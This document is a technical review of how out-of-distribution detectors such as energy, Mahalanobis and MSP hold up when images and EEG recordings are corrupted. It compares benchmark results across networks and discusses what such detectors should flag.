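| Mahalanobis++ | 90.5% | 62.0% | 92.9% | 75.9% |
| NNGuide | 70.1% | 71.1% | 93.4% | 78.1% |

The AUROC of the last-layer Mahalanobis score and of ViM falls far below 50% on both networks. For it to reach 26%, corruption must have raised the scores of known images more than those of new ones. Erasing the difference between known and new classes would only have brought the AUROC down to about 50%.

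The reversal is strongest on iNaturalist. With the ResNet-50, Mahalanobis scored 76.9% there on clean images and 9.6% on corrupted ones. Reversing the ranking of the corrupted images would raise the score to 90.4%, compared with energy's 64.5% on the same images. So the features still carry a lot of information about which images are new, and Lee and colleagues can separate the two groups well when they use the true labels to find the right direction in feature space. On ImageNet-O, however, Mahalanobis with RegNetY dropped from 90.4% to 50.3%, so the ranking disappeared but didn't reverse.

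Energy's result depends heavily on the network. It lost 9 points on RegNetY and 29 on the ResNet-50. The bell-curve model from the one-sided tests gives a rough idea of what those losses mean. In units of σ√2, the gap between ID and OOD images shrank from 1.06 to 0.71 on RegNetY, a loss of a third. On the ResNet-50 it shrank from 1.26 to 0.28, a loss of nearly four fifths. For Mahalanobis, the gap went from 0.86 to −0.64 and from 1.23 to −0.77. (These are averages over many different tests, so the model is only a guide.)

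An AUROC of 76% can also make a detector seem better than it is. On RegNetY, energy's FPR95 rose from 38% to 69%, so a detector that accepts 95% of the corrupted known images would also accept more than two thirds of the new ones. On the ResNet-50, it would accept 87%, and a Mahalanobis detector would accept 98% on both networks. These figures assume that someone has reset the threshold for the corrupted images.

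GradNorm is the exception, because it improved by 20 points on RegNetY. It fell by 11 points on the ResNet-50 and ended up at about the same level on both networks, so the improvement reflects a poor clean result on RegNetY and doesn't show that corruption helps GradNorm. On clean ImageNet-O, GradNorm scored 34.2% with RegNetY, which is already a reversed ranking.

ODIN shows the same pattern with the networks swapped. On the ResNet-50, its AUROC on iNaturalist rose from 51.1% to 92.2% under corruption. ODIN is a variant of MSP, which reached 91.7% on the same clean images, so ODIN's low clean AUROC may partly reflect its settings. When a score does badly on clean images, a small loss or even a gain under corruption is weak evidence of robustness.

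### Are stored training statistics to blame?

On clean images with RegNetY, the eight rival methods that need no stored training statistics average 81.9%, and the eleven that need them average 83.6%. On corrupted images, the averages fall to 76.9% and 50.5%, respectively. Lee and colleagues suggest that knowledge of the training set normally helps but no longer matches the test images once conditions change.

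This fits the group averages on RegNetY, but it can't be the whole explanation. NNGuide also relies on stored training features, and it lost nothing on RegNetY. Mahalanobis++ is an even better comparison, because it keeps the same kind of record as the plain Mahalanobis score and differs only in scaling the feature vectors. On the corrupted ResNet-50 images, that change raised the AUROC from 22% to 76%, 15 points above energy. On RegNetY, energy beat Mahalanobis++ by 14 points.

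So a detector with a fixed record of the training features can do better than the energy score under heavy corruption, at least on one network. Its performance seems to depend heavily on what it compares with that record.

### CIFAR-100 and the transformers

The collapse doesn't appear on CIFAR-100. The next table covers the WideResNet and two vision transformers, ViT-Tiny and Swin-T. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the ImageNet-pretrained transformers on CIFAR-100 to 80% and 85% accuracy. Each cell gives the clean AUROC, then the corrupted one.

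| Score | WideResNet | ViT-Tiny | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 75.3% → 61.6% | 79.8% → 57.0% | 84.3% → 63.4% |
| Energy | 76.8% → 64.3% | 84.8% → 61.2% | 89.8% → 68.4% |
| KNN | 81.2% → 65.4% | 79.6% → 56.8% | 88.5% → 64.9% |
| ViM | 75.6% → 62.9% | 85.1% → 58.8% | 66.3% → 45.8% |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 70.0% → 59.2% | 35.6% → 32.4% | 41.1% → 33.1% |
| Mahalanobis, multi-layer | 86.4% → 61.0% | 88.4% → 66.0% | 45.5% → 33.8% |
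| Relative Mahalanobis | 82.5% → 64.7% | 86.9% → 63.6% | 87.7% → 58.1% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 75.5% → 63.3% | 87.1% → 66.3% | 91.5% → 69.8% |

On the WideResNet, energy lost 12 points and Mahalanobis lost 11. Energy's lead was 7 points on clean images and 5 on corrupted ones, whereas on RegNetY it had grown from 5 points to 50. The group averages are also close on corrupted images, at 62.5% for the methods without stored statistics and 65.3% for those with them. (The second figure includes OODD, a method that keeps learning during the test. Without it, the average is 63.4%.)

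The choice of OOD set can change which score performs better. ViM scored 72.6% and energy 60.5% against corrupted house numbers, but ViM scored 55.1% and energy 61.1% against corrupted textures.

On the transformers, energy lost 24 and 21 points, more than twice its loss on RegNetY. KNN and Mahalanobis++ lost about as much, so keeping training statistics made little difference there. Under corruption, Mahalanobis++ performed slightly better than energy on both transformers.

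The last-layer Mahalanobis scores on the transformers aren't evidence of a reversal under corruption, because they were already backwards on clean images, at 35.6% for ViT-Tiny and 41.1% for Swin-T. A further drop of 3 or 8 points under corruption therefore reveals little about the effect of corruption. Scaling the feature vectors to length one raised the clean results to 87.1% and 91.5%, so the problem seems to involve the lengths of the vectors. Müller and Hein had already seen large differences between similar ImageNet models on clean images. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ID images, the plain Mahalanobis score accepted 58.2% of one OOD set on one network, but only 31.3% on a comparable vision transformer.

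These experiments don't show why ImageNet and CIFAR-100 gave such different results, because the image size, number of classes, OOD sets and networks all differed too. AugMix, which is designed to make networks robust to corruption, may have protected the WideResNet's features, but KNN and Mahalanobis++ also stayed above 50% on the transformers. The most useful missing test would be to compute both energy and Mahalanobis scores on a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, which would separate the effect of the architecture from that of the dataset.

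### CLIP

Lee and colleagues also tested the image-text model CLIP, with ImageNet as the ID data. CLIP has no ordinary classification layer, so they compared four detectors designed for such models. The simplest, MCM, compares an image with a text description of each known class and uses the strength of the best match as its score.

| Detector for CLIP | AUROC, clean | AUROC, corrupted | FPR95, clean | FPR95, corrupted |
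|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 96.4% | 81.4% | 14.4% | 63.1% |
| GL-MCM | 93.8% | 82.9% | 22.3% | 57.5% |
| LoCoOp | 97.1% | 84.2% | 10.7% | 58.0% |
| AdaNeg | 95.6% | 77.1% | 10.5% | 66.6% |

The corrupted AUROCs are higher than most of those on RegNetY, so a strong general-purpose model seems to help. But corruption still lowers AUROC by 11 to 19 points, a loss similar to or larger than energy's on RegNetY. The share of OOD images accepted also rises from 10–22% to 57–67%. None of the four is an energy or Mahalanobis score, so the results don't show how either would do on CLIP's features.

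### Do other groups find the same?

*Tail Cues, Principal Corrections* (Yang, Chen and Huang, 2026) provides a reasonably direct check for energy. It also used all 15 corruptions at the highest severity and corrupted the OOD images in the same way. Four of its six OOD sets (Places, SUN, iNaturalist and Textures) overlap with those of Lee and colleagues.

Before any adaptation, energy's average AUROC was 64.1% on a ResNet-50 and 68.0% on ViT-B/16, a transformer larger than ViT-Tiny and trained on ImageNet. On the four datasets used in both tests, the ResNet-50 averaged 67.5%, compared with 61.3% in Lee and colleagues' test. Both groups found iNaturalist the easiest, followed by SUN, Places and Textures. Despite the six-point difference, energy kept some ability to rank images in both tests but was a weak detector at this severity.

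The ViT-B/16 result also helps separate the effect of architecture from that of dataset, although only partly and only for energy. On the four shared sets, the ViT-B/16 averages 71.9%, better than the ResNet-50 but worse than RegNetY's 79.3%. The loss evidently affects transformers too, and whether a network is convolutional doesn't determine how large the loss is.

Li and Shelhamer used scores based on the classifier's confidence, which are closer to MSP than to energy. With corrupted CIFAR-10 as the ID data, a frozen AugMix-trained WideResNet had an AUROC of 77.9% against corrupted house numbers and 77.6% against corrupted CIFAR-100 images. It is a little surprising that the two results are so similar, since CIFAR-100 photos look much more like CIFAR-10 photos than house numbers do.

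Their ImageNet result is far worse. A frozen ResNet-50 had an AUROC of 43.5% against corrupted ImageNet-O, so a score with no stored feature statistics can also fall below chance. Lee and colleagues report 55.6% for MSP with the same type of network and the same OOD set. Different trained weights or image processing might explain the gap. ImageNet-O also puts this network at a disadvantage, because its creators selected images that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence. The 43.5% is therefore not good evidence that corruption itself reverses confidence scores.

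None of these independent tests includes the Mahalanobis score. The evidence that it collapses under joint corruption comes from Lee and colleagues, who ran the rival scores themselves in a paper promoting their own detector, so they had little reason to tune a competitor carefully. But poor tuning would normally hurt the clean results too, and on the clean ResNet-50 test Mahalanobis came within a point of energy. Poor tuning alone therefore seems unlikely to explain why Mahalanobis scored 22% under joint corruption while energy scored 61%.

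The paper's tables seem to contain at least one error. On clean Places images with the ResNet-50, they list an AUROC of 78.6% for the largest logit and 89.6% for energy, although the two scores are usually almost identical and their FPR95 values on those images differ by less than a point. The error doesn't affect the results for energy or Mahalanobis. The code is public, so another group could check the main result fairly easily.

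### The most severe corruption only

Corruption at severity 5 greatly reduces classification accuracy. The frozen ResNet-50 classified only 18.2% of the corrupted ImageNet images correctly in Li and Shelhamer's test and 17.7% in Yang, Chen and Huang's. ViT-B/16 classified 49.8% correctly, compared with about 84% on clean images.

Such damage can justify flagging many known images, but not accepting new classes more readily than known ones, as Mahalanobis and ViM did. If the damage had made both groups of images unrecognizable, a sensible detector would have flagged them at about the same rate, and its AUROC would have been close to 50%.

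Because the benchmark uses a single severity, it also can't show whether the Mahalanobis ranking reverses in light haze or only in dense fog, and the practical importance of the result depends on this. Averaging over 15 corruptions also hides how much the results vary between them. An average of 26% could come from similar results on every corruption, or from near-total reversals on some and ordinary results on others.

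Real scenes can also mix conditions. Lee and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 on batches that each mixed images with different corruptions. With all 15 corruptions in the mix, energy had an AUROC of 63.0% and MSP 62.7%, close to their averages when each batch had a single corruption. The test did not include Mahalanobis.

The assumption that known and new images are equally corrupted is harder to defend. Lee and colleagues tested cases where it fails, but only for DART, on RegNetY with iNaturalist as the OOD set. DART's AUROC was at least 90% when the known and new images had different types of corruption. When the known images had severity 5 and the new ones severity 1 or 3, its AUROC fell below 1%, meaning it almost always ranked new images as more familiar than known ones. Lee and colleagues consider such a difference in severity unlikely in a shared environment, but two objects in the same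 scene can easily be corrupted to different degrees, because fog obscures distant objects more than near ones and motion blur depends on how fast an object crosses the picture.

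## Can the scores detect the corruption itself, and should they?

In most of the results so far, a corrupted picture of a known class counts as in-distribution, so a high Mahalanobis distance on a blurred photo of a dog is an error. Other researchers want a detector to flag anything unlike the training data, and they would consider the same score correct.

On photographs, energy detects severe corruption well, and Mahalanobis does moderately well. On brain recordings, both scores sometimes rank altered inputs as more familiar than unaltered ones. On ImageNet networks, both are worse than MSP at identifying images the classifier gets wrong.

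### Three jobs for a detector

The dispute is about what a detector is for. The table shows what a perfect detector would do under each of three goals.

| Input | New-class detection | Shift detection | Failure detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred dog, classified as a dog | Accept | Flag | Accept |
| Blurred dog, classified as a cat | Accept | Flag | Flag |
| Clear dog, classified as a cat | Accept | Accept | Flag |
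| Object from a new class | Flag | Flag | Flag |

**New-class detection** is the goal of the full-spectrum benchmarks. A blurred photo of a dog still has a correct label, and a good classifier should find it. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky add that someone who wants to collect new data, or teach a classifier new classes, needs to know which objects are new, and blurry pictures of old ones would get in the way.

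Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, also think that many users would rather have a model that handles noisy images, or images from another hospital, than one that merely flags them. They found that the two aims can conflict: outlier exposure, which trains a network to be uncertain about example outliers, lowered a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy on covariate-shifted images by more than 10%.

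This goal falls short under heavy corruption. A perfect new-class detector would accept every known-class image at severity 5, but a ResNet-50 would misclassify more than four in five of them.

Guille-Escuret and colleagues aim to detect the shift itself. They argue that it can be easier to warn about an input than to classify it correctly, and they worry that benchmarks made up only of new classes produce detectors that catch only the kinds of shift their designers expected. They also point out that a post-hoc detector doesn't change the classifier's accuracy, whereas training for robustness may reduce accuracy on normal images (the evidence on this is mixed). Sometimes the shift matters even if the classifier is still accurate, for instance when a system needs to know whether a picture is AI-generated.

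Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues (2024), in *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?*, instead want to find faults in imaging equipment. For that use, the corruption itself is what needs to be reported, and there may be no classifier.

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) give the fullest defense of failure detection in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*. They observe that most papers on OOD detection present it as a way to prevent classifier errors, but test whether a detector can recognize images from another dataset. The usual evaluation even credits a detector for accepting a familiar image that the classifier gets wrong. They also argue that there is no objective way to say how much blur makes a dog an "outlier", while anyone with the true label can check whether the classifier was right.

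Reza Averly and Wei-Lun Chao similarly proposed in 2023 that a detector should reject whatever the deployed model would misclassify. Viviers and colleagues object that each model then has its own criteria for rejecting data, even on the same dataset, and that the approach needs a good classifier to begin with. The second objection is fair for equipment monitoring. The first seems less of a problem, because a foggy picture can be safe for one classifier and not for another. At severity 5, ViT-B/16 gets about half of the images right, so flagging all of them would discard far more correct answers than with the ResNet-50.

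### Corruption as the target in photographs

Guille-Escuret and colleagues built the BROAD (Benchmarking Resilience Over Anomaly Diversity) benchmark for shift detection. Its twelve datasets cover five kinds of unusual input: new classes, adversarial attacks (small changes designed to fool a classifier), synthetic images, corruptions, and images that show two known classes. The known inputs are clean ImageNet photos. The table gives AUROCs for two of the five kinds. The corrupted images are all at severity 5.

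| Score | ResNet-50, new classes | ResNet-50, corruption | ViT, new classes | ViT, corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 67.3% | 86.7% | 90.6% | 78.6% |
| Energy | 73.8% | 91.1% | 95.5% | 83.8% |
| ViM | 81.6% | 87.0% | 95.8% | 79.8% |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 72.3% | 75.2% | 97.4% | 83.3% |
| Mahalanobis, first block | 63.5% | 76.5% | 53.4% | 31.5% |
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 72.7% | 89.4% | 89.2% | 95.6% |

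On the ResNet-50, all six scores detected corruption better than new classes. On the vision transformer, energy and last-layer Mahalanobis detected new classes better than corruption. Part of this difference comes from the new-class images, which include ImageNet-O, a set that is unusually hard for a ResNet-50. But the corruption results also differ between the models. Energy detected corruption 16 points better than last-layer Mahalanobis on the ResNet-50 and about equally well on the transformer.

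Averaging the Mahalanobis distance over all layers helped detect corruption on both networks, but corruption is not always easiest to detect in the early layers. On the transformer, the distance after the first block scored the corrupted image as more familiar than the clean one in more than two thirds of pairs.

Results on corruption are also weak evidence about the other kinds of shift. Averaged over all five kinds, last-layer Mahalanobis was the best single score on the transformer, at 77.6%, but the third worst of 17 on the ResNet-50, at 62.2%.

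Mondal and colleagues ran a larger comparison of 21 post-hoc methods on a ResNet-50. They tuned the methods on new-class images and then tested them on covariate shifts, so no method had practiced on corruption. Their ImageNet-C images come from OpenOOD, whose sample mixes all five severities. The main AUROCs for telling corrupted from clean images were:

- KNN: 85.0%
- ViM: 84.9%
- energy: 82.5%
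- relative Mahalanobis: 79.8%
- MSP: 78.5%
- Mahalanobis: 69.1%

The figures for KNN, ViM and Mahalanobis are within two points of those in *OpenMIBOOD*, so the modest result for plain Mahalanobis is probably not due to one implementation. Energy's figure is lower here than in BROAD, which makes sense because BROAD uses only the highest severity. Gram, which uses correlations between the channels within a layer, was the best method at 88.0%. Mondal and colleagues' own method, which reshapes the features before computing the energy, reached 84.7%.

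Results for multi-layer Mahalanobis vary much more. In this comparison, a multi-layer version scored 46.7%, while BROAD's equal-weight average scored 89.4% on the same type of network. The corruption severities differ, but that seems unlikely to explain a gap of more than 40 points, so how a method combines its layers probably matters a lot.

The same comparison includes ImageNet-V2, the newly collected set of ordinary photos, on which energy scored 58.6%, MSP 58.5% and Mahalanobis 51.7%. The scores barely respond to new ordinary photos, which suggests that their response to ImageNet-C reflects the damage and not just the newness of the images.

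CovariateFlow, a method by Viviers and colleagues, doesn't use a classifier. It splits an image into a smooth, low-frequency part and the remaining fine detail, then learns how likely the detail is given the smooth part. They give two reasons for this approach. Resizing an image can alter its fine detail, and networks that compress an image into features tend to act as low-pass filters, which may remove the noise needed for detection.

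They define covariate shift in the same terms, as a change in the fine detail while the distribution of the smooth part stays about the same. This definition fits sensor noise well but brightness badly, because brightening a picture changes its smooth part, which they count as a semantic change.

### Brain recordings at graded severity

Bomatter and Gouk (2026) varied the severity of corruption step by step in *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, whereas photographic benchmarks often report a single average over many corruptions. Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The study used two hospital datasets: TUAB, where the classifier decides whether a recording is normal, and CAUEEG, where it distinguishes normal cognition, mild impairment and dementia.

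They took two-second segments from the test recordings and altered each in five ways. The altered set contains the same patients and the same moments as the original set, so the alteration is the only difference between them. The five alterations imitate plausible mistakes:

- *Resampling* imitates a recording made at the wrong sampling rate. The classifier expects 100 measurements a second, and at higher rates the signal looks too smooth.
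- *Channel shuffling* swaps electrodes, as if someone had plugged them into the wrong sockets.
- *Re-referencing* changes the electrode or combination of electrodes against which the voltages are measured.
- *High-pass filtering* removes slow activity.
- *Low-pass filtering* removes fast activity.

MSP, energy and Mahalanobis use the same trained classifier. SITN uses a separate generative model of normal recordings. It runs the model backwards to turn a segment into noise, then checks whether the result looks like the random noise the model started from in training. Bomatter and Gouk are also among SITN's inventors. The table gives AUROCs on TUAB in percent, ordered from mild to severe corruption, except for the three reference schemes, which have no such order.

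| Alteration | MSP | Energy | Mahalanobis | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling to 125, 150, 200 Hz | 51.7, 45.7, 38.3 | 50.0, 47.9, 45.1 | 54.8, 59.4, 65.4 | 94.7, 98.1, 98.9 |
| Shuffling 10%, 50%, 100% of channels | 54.9, 55.3, 52.6 | 49.4, 43.1, 39.1 | 58.3, 74.1, 77.5 | 75.4, 92.4, 94.2 |
| High-pass filter at 2, 4, 8 Hz | 51.4, 53.1, 44.6 | 55.8, 60.3, 68.4 | 34.8, 32.1, 28.5 | 60.4, 74.9, 87.2 |
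| Low-pass filter at 45, 30, 15 Hz | 49.9, 50.0, 51.1 | 50.2, 51.1, 53.6 | 50.0, 50.6, 54.1 | 82.2, 98.6, 99.0 |
| Reference: Cz, T7/T8, bipolar | 51.7, 58.7, 75.2 | 43.5, 51.3, 62.1 | 85.1, 79.4, 78.6 | 99.8, 99.7, 99.6 |

The Mahalanobis score detected resampling, shuffling and re-referencing better than MSP and energy did, at every level and on both datasets. But under high-pass filtering, it usually ranked altered segments as more typical than unaltered ones, and this got worse as the filter removed more of the signal. On CAUEEG, its AUROC fell from 26.3% at 2 Hz to 25.2% at 4 Hz and 15.3% at 8 Hz. At 8 Hz, the altered segment was therefore closer to the nearest class mean than the unaltered one in about 85% of pairs.

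Energy tended to fail where Mahalanobis succeeded. On CAUEEG, energy detected the 8 Hz high-pass filter with an AUROC of 79.2%. But when the recordings used the single electrode Cz as their reference, energy's AUROC fell to 23.0% and Mahalanobis's rose to 92.5%. So neither score is consistently better at detecting damaged recordings, and someone who doesn't know which fault to expect can't choose between them in advance.

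More severe corruption was also not reliably easier to detect. In several rows of the table, the AUROC falls further below 50% as severity rises. A user who tested a score only on mild corruption and assumed that severe corruption would be easier to detect could be badly wrong.

These results come from one type of network on one kind of signal, and they don't transfer directly to photographs. MSP and energy were well above chance at detecting corruption on ImageNet, but mostly weren't here. Bomatter and Gouk suspect that vision benchmarks overstate how well scores like these work, because the benchmarks consist mainly of new classes and sometimes allow training on sample outliers. That can't fully explain the difference, since the ImageNet-C results above involve no new classes.

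### Finding the classifier's mistakes

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky recomputed their ImageNet-OOD results with failure detection as the goal. An image now counts as in-distribution only if the classifier labels it correctly, so misclassified ImageNet-C photos count as out-of-distribution, along with images from new classes.

| ImageNet-C against ImageNet-OOD | New-class detection | Failure detection |
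|---|---|---|
| MSP | 55.5% | 80.8% |
| Largest logit | 52.3% | 76.9% |
| Energy | 51.5% | 75.5% |
| ViM | 46.4% | 70.7% |
| ReAct | 41.4% | 60.2% |
| Mahalanobis | 43.6% | 57.1% |
| KNN | 39.7% | 51.9% |

Both columns use the same scores, networks and pictures, so energy improves from almost useless to respectable through the change in definition alone. Much of what looked like failure in the new-class test was energy assigning high scores to pictures that the classifier had misclassified. Mahalanobis improves less and remains weak under either definition. Even on clean ImageNet, its failure-detection AUROC is only 65.9%, compared with 83.1% for energy and 86.9% for MSP.

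New-class detection can reward the wrong behavior. On clean images, the largest logit beat MSP by 0.7 points at new-class detection but lost to it by 2.8 points at failure detection. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky compared how the two scores ranked each group of images and found that the largest logit was no better at flagging new classes. Its lead came from rating misclassified known images as more familiar, which a new-class test counts as a success.

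Jaeger and colleagues tested failure detection on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with all 15 standard corruptions at all five severities, along with several other kinds of shift. They measured the error rate among accepted inputs, averaged over all possible thresholds. This measure depends on the classifier's accuracy as well as how well the score ranks the inputs. With AUROC, a method that makes the classifier worse can still score well, because the worse classifier's mistakes can be easier to spot. MSP was the best method overall, ahead of several specially trained alternatives.

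MSP does well here, as expected, since it is the classifier's own estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. But a classifier can also be confident about damaged inputs, as the EEG study shows. Bomatter and Gouk mixed normal TUAB segments with an equal number resampled to 200 Hz and compared three ways of rejecting inputs.

| Rejection rule | Normal only: kept | Normal only: accuracy | Mixed: kept | Mixed: accuracy |
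|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 80.5% | 100% | 67.5% |
| MSP | 88.1% | 83.8% | 89.2% | 69.3% |
| SITN | 98.5% | 80.8% | 49.5% | 80.7% |
| Both | 86.9% | 84.1% | 43.7% | 84.1% |

The drop from 80.5% to 67.5% implies an accuracy of about 54.5% on the resampled half, where guessing gives 50%. MSP removed hard normal segments but few of the resampled ones. SITN removed almost all of the resampled segments but didn't separate hard normal segments from easy ones. Using both gave the highest accuracy in each test.

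In this example, shift detection and failure detection lead to nearly the same action, because the classifier was almost guessing on the shifted data. But low-pass filtering had less effect on the dementia classifier, and SITN still detected the strongest filtering with an AUROC of 99.4%. In that case, a strict shift detector would reject many recordings that the classifier could still handle.

### Do features and confidence measure the wrong thing?

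Li and colleagues argue that no adjustment can make these scores reliable, because the scores don't measure what users want to know, which is the probability that an input came from a different distribution. A feature-based score like Mahalanobis measures whether an input's features lie far from those seen in training, while a logit-based score like energy or MSP measures how unsure the classifier is about the label.

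Their basic example is a classifier trained only to separate trucks from cars. It doesn't need to learn what distinguishes a dog from a truck to do this. If a dog shares the few features that the network uses to recognize trucks, the network will classify it as a truck with high confidence. To test this on real images, they trained a ResNet-18 on airplanes, cats and trucks, reaching 95% accuracy, and then gave it images of dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost completely with those of the cats, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7%.

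For ImageNet networks, they split the Mahalanobis score's errors into parts. They first trained a linear classifier to separate known from new images, using the features and the true labels. They treat this "oracle" classifier's errors as unavoidable for any feature-based score. On ImageNet-OOD, these errors stayed above 5% even for a very large DINOv2 model. They then recomputed the Mahalanobis score using only the 32 to 256 feature directions that worked best for a given OOD set. This raised its AUROC by more than 10 points on average, so directions irrelevant to the task were masking useful ones. But the best directions for one OOD set made the score worse on others, and a user who doesn't know which OOD inputs to expect can't choose them.

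Confidence has different problems. Many ordinary ImageNet photos show several known objects, so the classifier is rightly unsure which label to give. The logit-based scores separated these photos from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%. The classifiers were also as confident about pictures of stripes, which aren't an ImageNet class, as about known objects.

The core of the argument is sound, because no score computed from a network's features can distinguish two inputs that the network maps to the same features. The claim that the oracle's remaining error is unavoidable is weaker, because the oracle is linear and the Mahalanobis score is not. If the new images surrounded the known ones, no flat boundary could separate them, but a distance from the center could. The oracle is therefore a useful estimate of what the features contain, but not a strict limit.

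The argument also works better for new classes than for corruption. Energy's 91.1% on BROAD's corruptions is hard to reconcile with the idea that a classifier's outputs can't reveal a shift. Bomatter and Gouk regard their EEG results as strong support for Li and colleagues, and the results for MSP and energy fit that reading. The Mahalanobis results point to a narrower problem. The AUROC was 15.3%, far below the 50% expected by chance, so the features still carried information about the high-pass filter, but the distance formula ranked the segments in the wrong direction.

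Li and colleagues also doubt that modeling the input distribution itself would do better, because knowing how common an input is among known data doesn't reveal how common it is among new data. In their example, known and new inputs follow bell curves centered at 0 and 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A model that fits the known inputs perfectly flags values far from 0 on either side and has an AUROC of about 86%. A model centered far to the left fits them terribly, but it assigns lower probability to higher values and reaches 92%, the best possible result.

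They found a similar effect in the Mahalanobis score. When they gradually replaced the measured covariance matrix of a ResNet-50's features with one that treats all directions alike, the model fitted the known data less well and detected new classes better.

In the bell-curve example, though, the badly fitting model scores higher only because the new inputs lie on the right. If they were centered at −2, its AUROC would be 8%, while the accurate model's would still be 86%. Someone who can't predict where the new inputs will fall has good reason to prefer the accurate model.

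The EEG study supports both sides of this dispute. Raw likelihood under the generative model had an AUROC of only 1.6% for the 15 Hz low-pass filter on TUAB, because the model assigned especially high likelihoods to smooth signals. But a score that flags both unusually high and unusually low likelihoods reached 97.5% with the same model, and SITN reached 99.0%. Generative models can evidently detect this kind of damage, as long as the score doesn't treat every high-likelihood input as normal.

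Li and colleagues point out that designers try to keep a classifier's output the same when an image is shifted, noisy or blurred, and that the better they succeed, the less information the output carries about those changes. BROAD allows a rough check, because vision transformers tend to withstand corruption better than a ResNet-50. As expected, energy detects corruption less well on the transformer (83.8%, compared with 91.1% on the ResNet-50), but last-layer Mahalanobis detects it better (83.3%, compared with 75.2%). The two networks differ in many respects, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but the trade-off may apply more to a classifier's confidence than to its features.

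## How does corruption change the features inside a network?

Corruption can shift a network's features, change their direction and length, and move the classes closer to each other. These changes don't always occur together. For example, feature vectors usually get shorter as images become less familiar, but impulse noise made them longer in one network. Features therefore commonly collapse under corruption, but not always. Most of the measurements below use only images of known classes, so they don't show whether new classes remain distinguishable.

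### Batch normalization with outdated statistics

In convolutional networks such as the standard ResNets, a batch-normalization layer computes, for each feature channel,

output = γ (x − μ) / σ + β,

where x is the incoming value, μ and σ are the channel's mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are constants learned in training. During training, μ and σ come from the current batch of images. Afterwards the network uses running averages collected over the training set, so that the result for one image doesn't depend on the others in its batch.

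Suppose a channel has a stored mean of 2 and a stored standard deviation of 0.5, with γ = 1 and β = 0. Clean inputs with these statistics produce outputs with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If a corruption raises the mean of the inputs to 3 and halves their standard deviation to 0.25, the layer still subtracts 2 and divides by 0.5, so its outputs have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The next layer then receives values that are off-center and differ half as much between images as they did in training.

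The next step is often a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. If the values follow a bell curve, it sets half of the clean values to zero but almost none of the corrupted ones. If the corruption had lowered the input mean to 1 instead, almost all the values would become zero and the channel would carry very little information.

Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, compared feature means and variances in a randomly chosen layer of a ResNet-50. Two batches of different clean images had similar statistics, and so did two batches of different noisy images. The statistics differed more between clean images and images with Gaussian noise, even when both batches showed the same pictures. They therefore seem to depend more on whether the images are noisy than on what they show, at least for this layer and this corruption.

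The layer can also magnify small shifts. Lee and colleagues found that in the last batch-normalization layer of a ResNet-50, γ/σ averages 23.3 and varies little across the 2,048 channels, so a change of 0.1 in a typical channel's average input changes its average output by 2.3. They use this figure to explain why known and new classes end up far apart, but the layer also multiplies a shift caused by fog. It multiplies the ordinary differences between images too, so a large factor doesn't by itself make the fog stand out more.

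Through these layers, outdated training statistics can affect even the energy score, which stores none of its own.

But outdated statistics can't fully explain the losses under corruption. Vision transformers normally use layer normalization, which calculates the mean and variance from the image being processed, so it has no stored values to become outdated. The energy score still lost more than 20 points on both CIFAR-100 transformers when known and new images were corrupted alike.

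### Changes in direction

Benz and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between the features of clean images and those of their corrupted versions. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. In a ResNet-50, the similarity fell steadily over the five severities of Gaussian noise. When Benz and colleagues replaced the stored means and variances with ones estimated from corrupted images, the similarity partly recovered at every severity.

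The outdated statistics therefore cause part of the change in direction. The damage to the image itself presumably causes the rest, since rescaling a channel cannot recover an edge that noise has hidden.

Classification accuracy gives a rough idea of the proportions. With statistics from 32 corrupted images, the ResNet-50's average accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 48.7%. Such a network gets about 76% of clean images right, so the new statistics recovered roughly a quarter of the lost accuracy. The true share may be larger, because 32 images give a noisy estimate of the statistics.

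### Changes in length

Cosine similarity ignores the length of feature vectors. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) measured length directly in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. They call any input from a shifted distribution out-of-distribution (OOD), including a noisy picture of a known class.

Researchers tested rotated MNIST digits in a four-layer network and noisy CIFAR-10 images in a small ResNet. At each layer, they divided the signal's average squared length for these shifted images by its average for ordinary ones. In the later layers, the signal weakened as the rotation or noise increased, and the effect grew from layer to layer. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet showed the same trend on sketches and other renditions of known objects.

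Their explanation is that a trained layer responds mainly to the few directions that training features occupy. For example, if a layer uses only the first of two features, a clean vector (4, 1) produces an output of 4, while a corrupted vector (1, 4) of the same length produces an output of 1. Consistent with this, they found that as the shift grew, a smaller share of each feature vector lay in the directions the next layer responds to most strongly.

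As the signal fades, the constants that the network adds at each layer, called biases, make up more of the output. Kang and colleagues calculated what the network would output if the signal in a late layer were zero. The result was close to the best constant prediction, meaning the best one that ignores the input. For a classifier, this prediction gives each class a probability equal to its frequency in the training set, which is 10% for each class in CIFAR-10. Across a range of datasets, including CIFAR-10-C, outputs moved closer to the constant prediction as inputs became easier to tell apart from the training data.

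When classes are equally common, a network returning to a learned default would give them nearly equal probabilities, but so would a network whose logits shrink toward zero, so results from classifiers alone can't separate the two explanations. In networks trained to predict both a value and its uncertainty, however, the predicted uncertainty rose as inputs became less familiar, which a general weakening of the outputs wouldn't explain.

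Kang and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified type of network that is deep and wide enough, training drives each layer toward passing on a single direction, and that inputs that miss this direction produce very small outputs. The evidence that foggy or noisy images miss it comes from the measurements, not the proof.

The shrinkage doesn't require outdated batch-normalization statistics. Kang and colleagues trained otherwise identical networks with batch normalization, layer normalization and no normalization, and found similar trends in all three.

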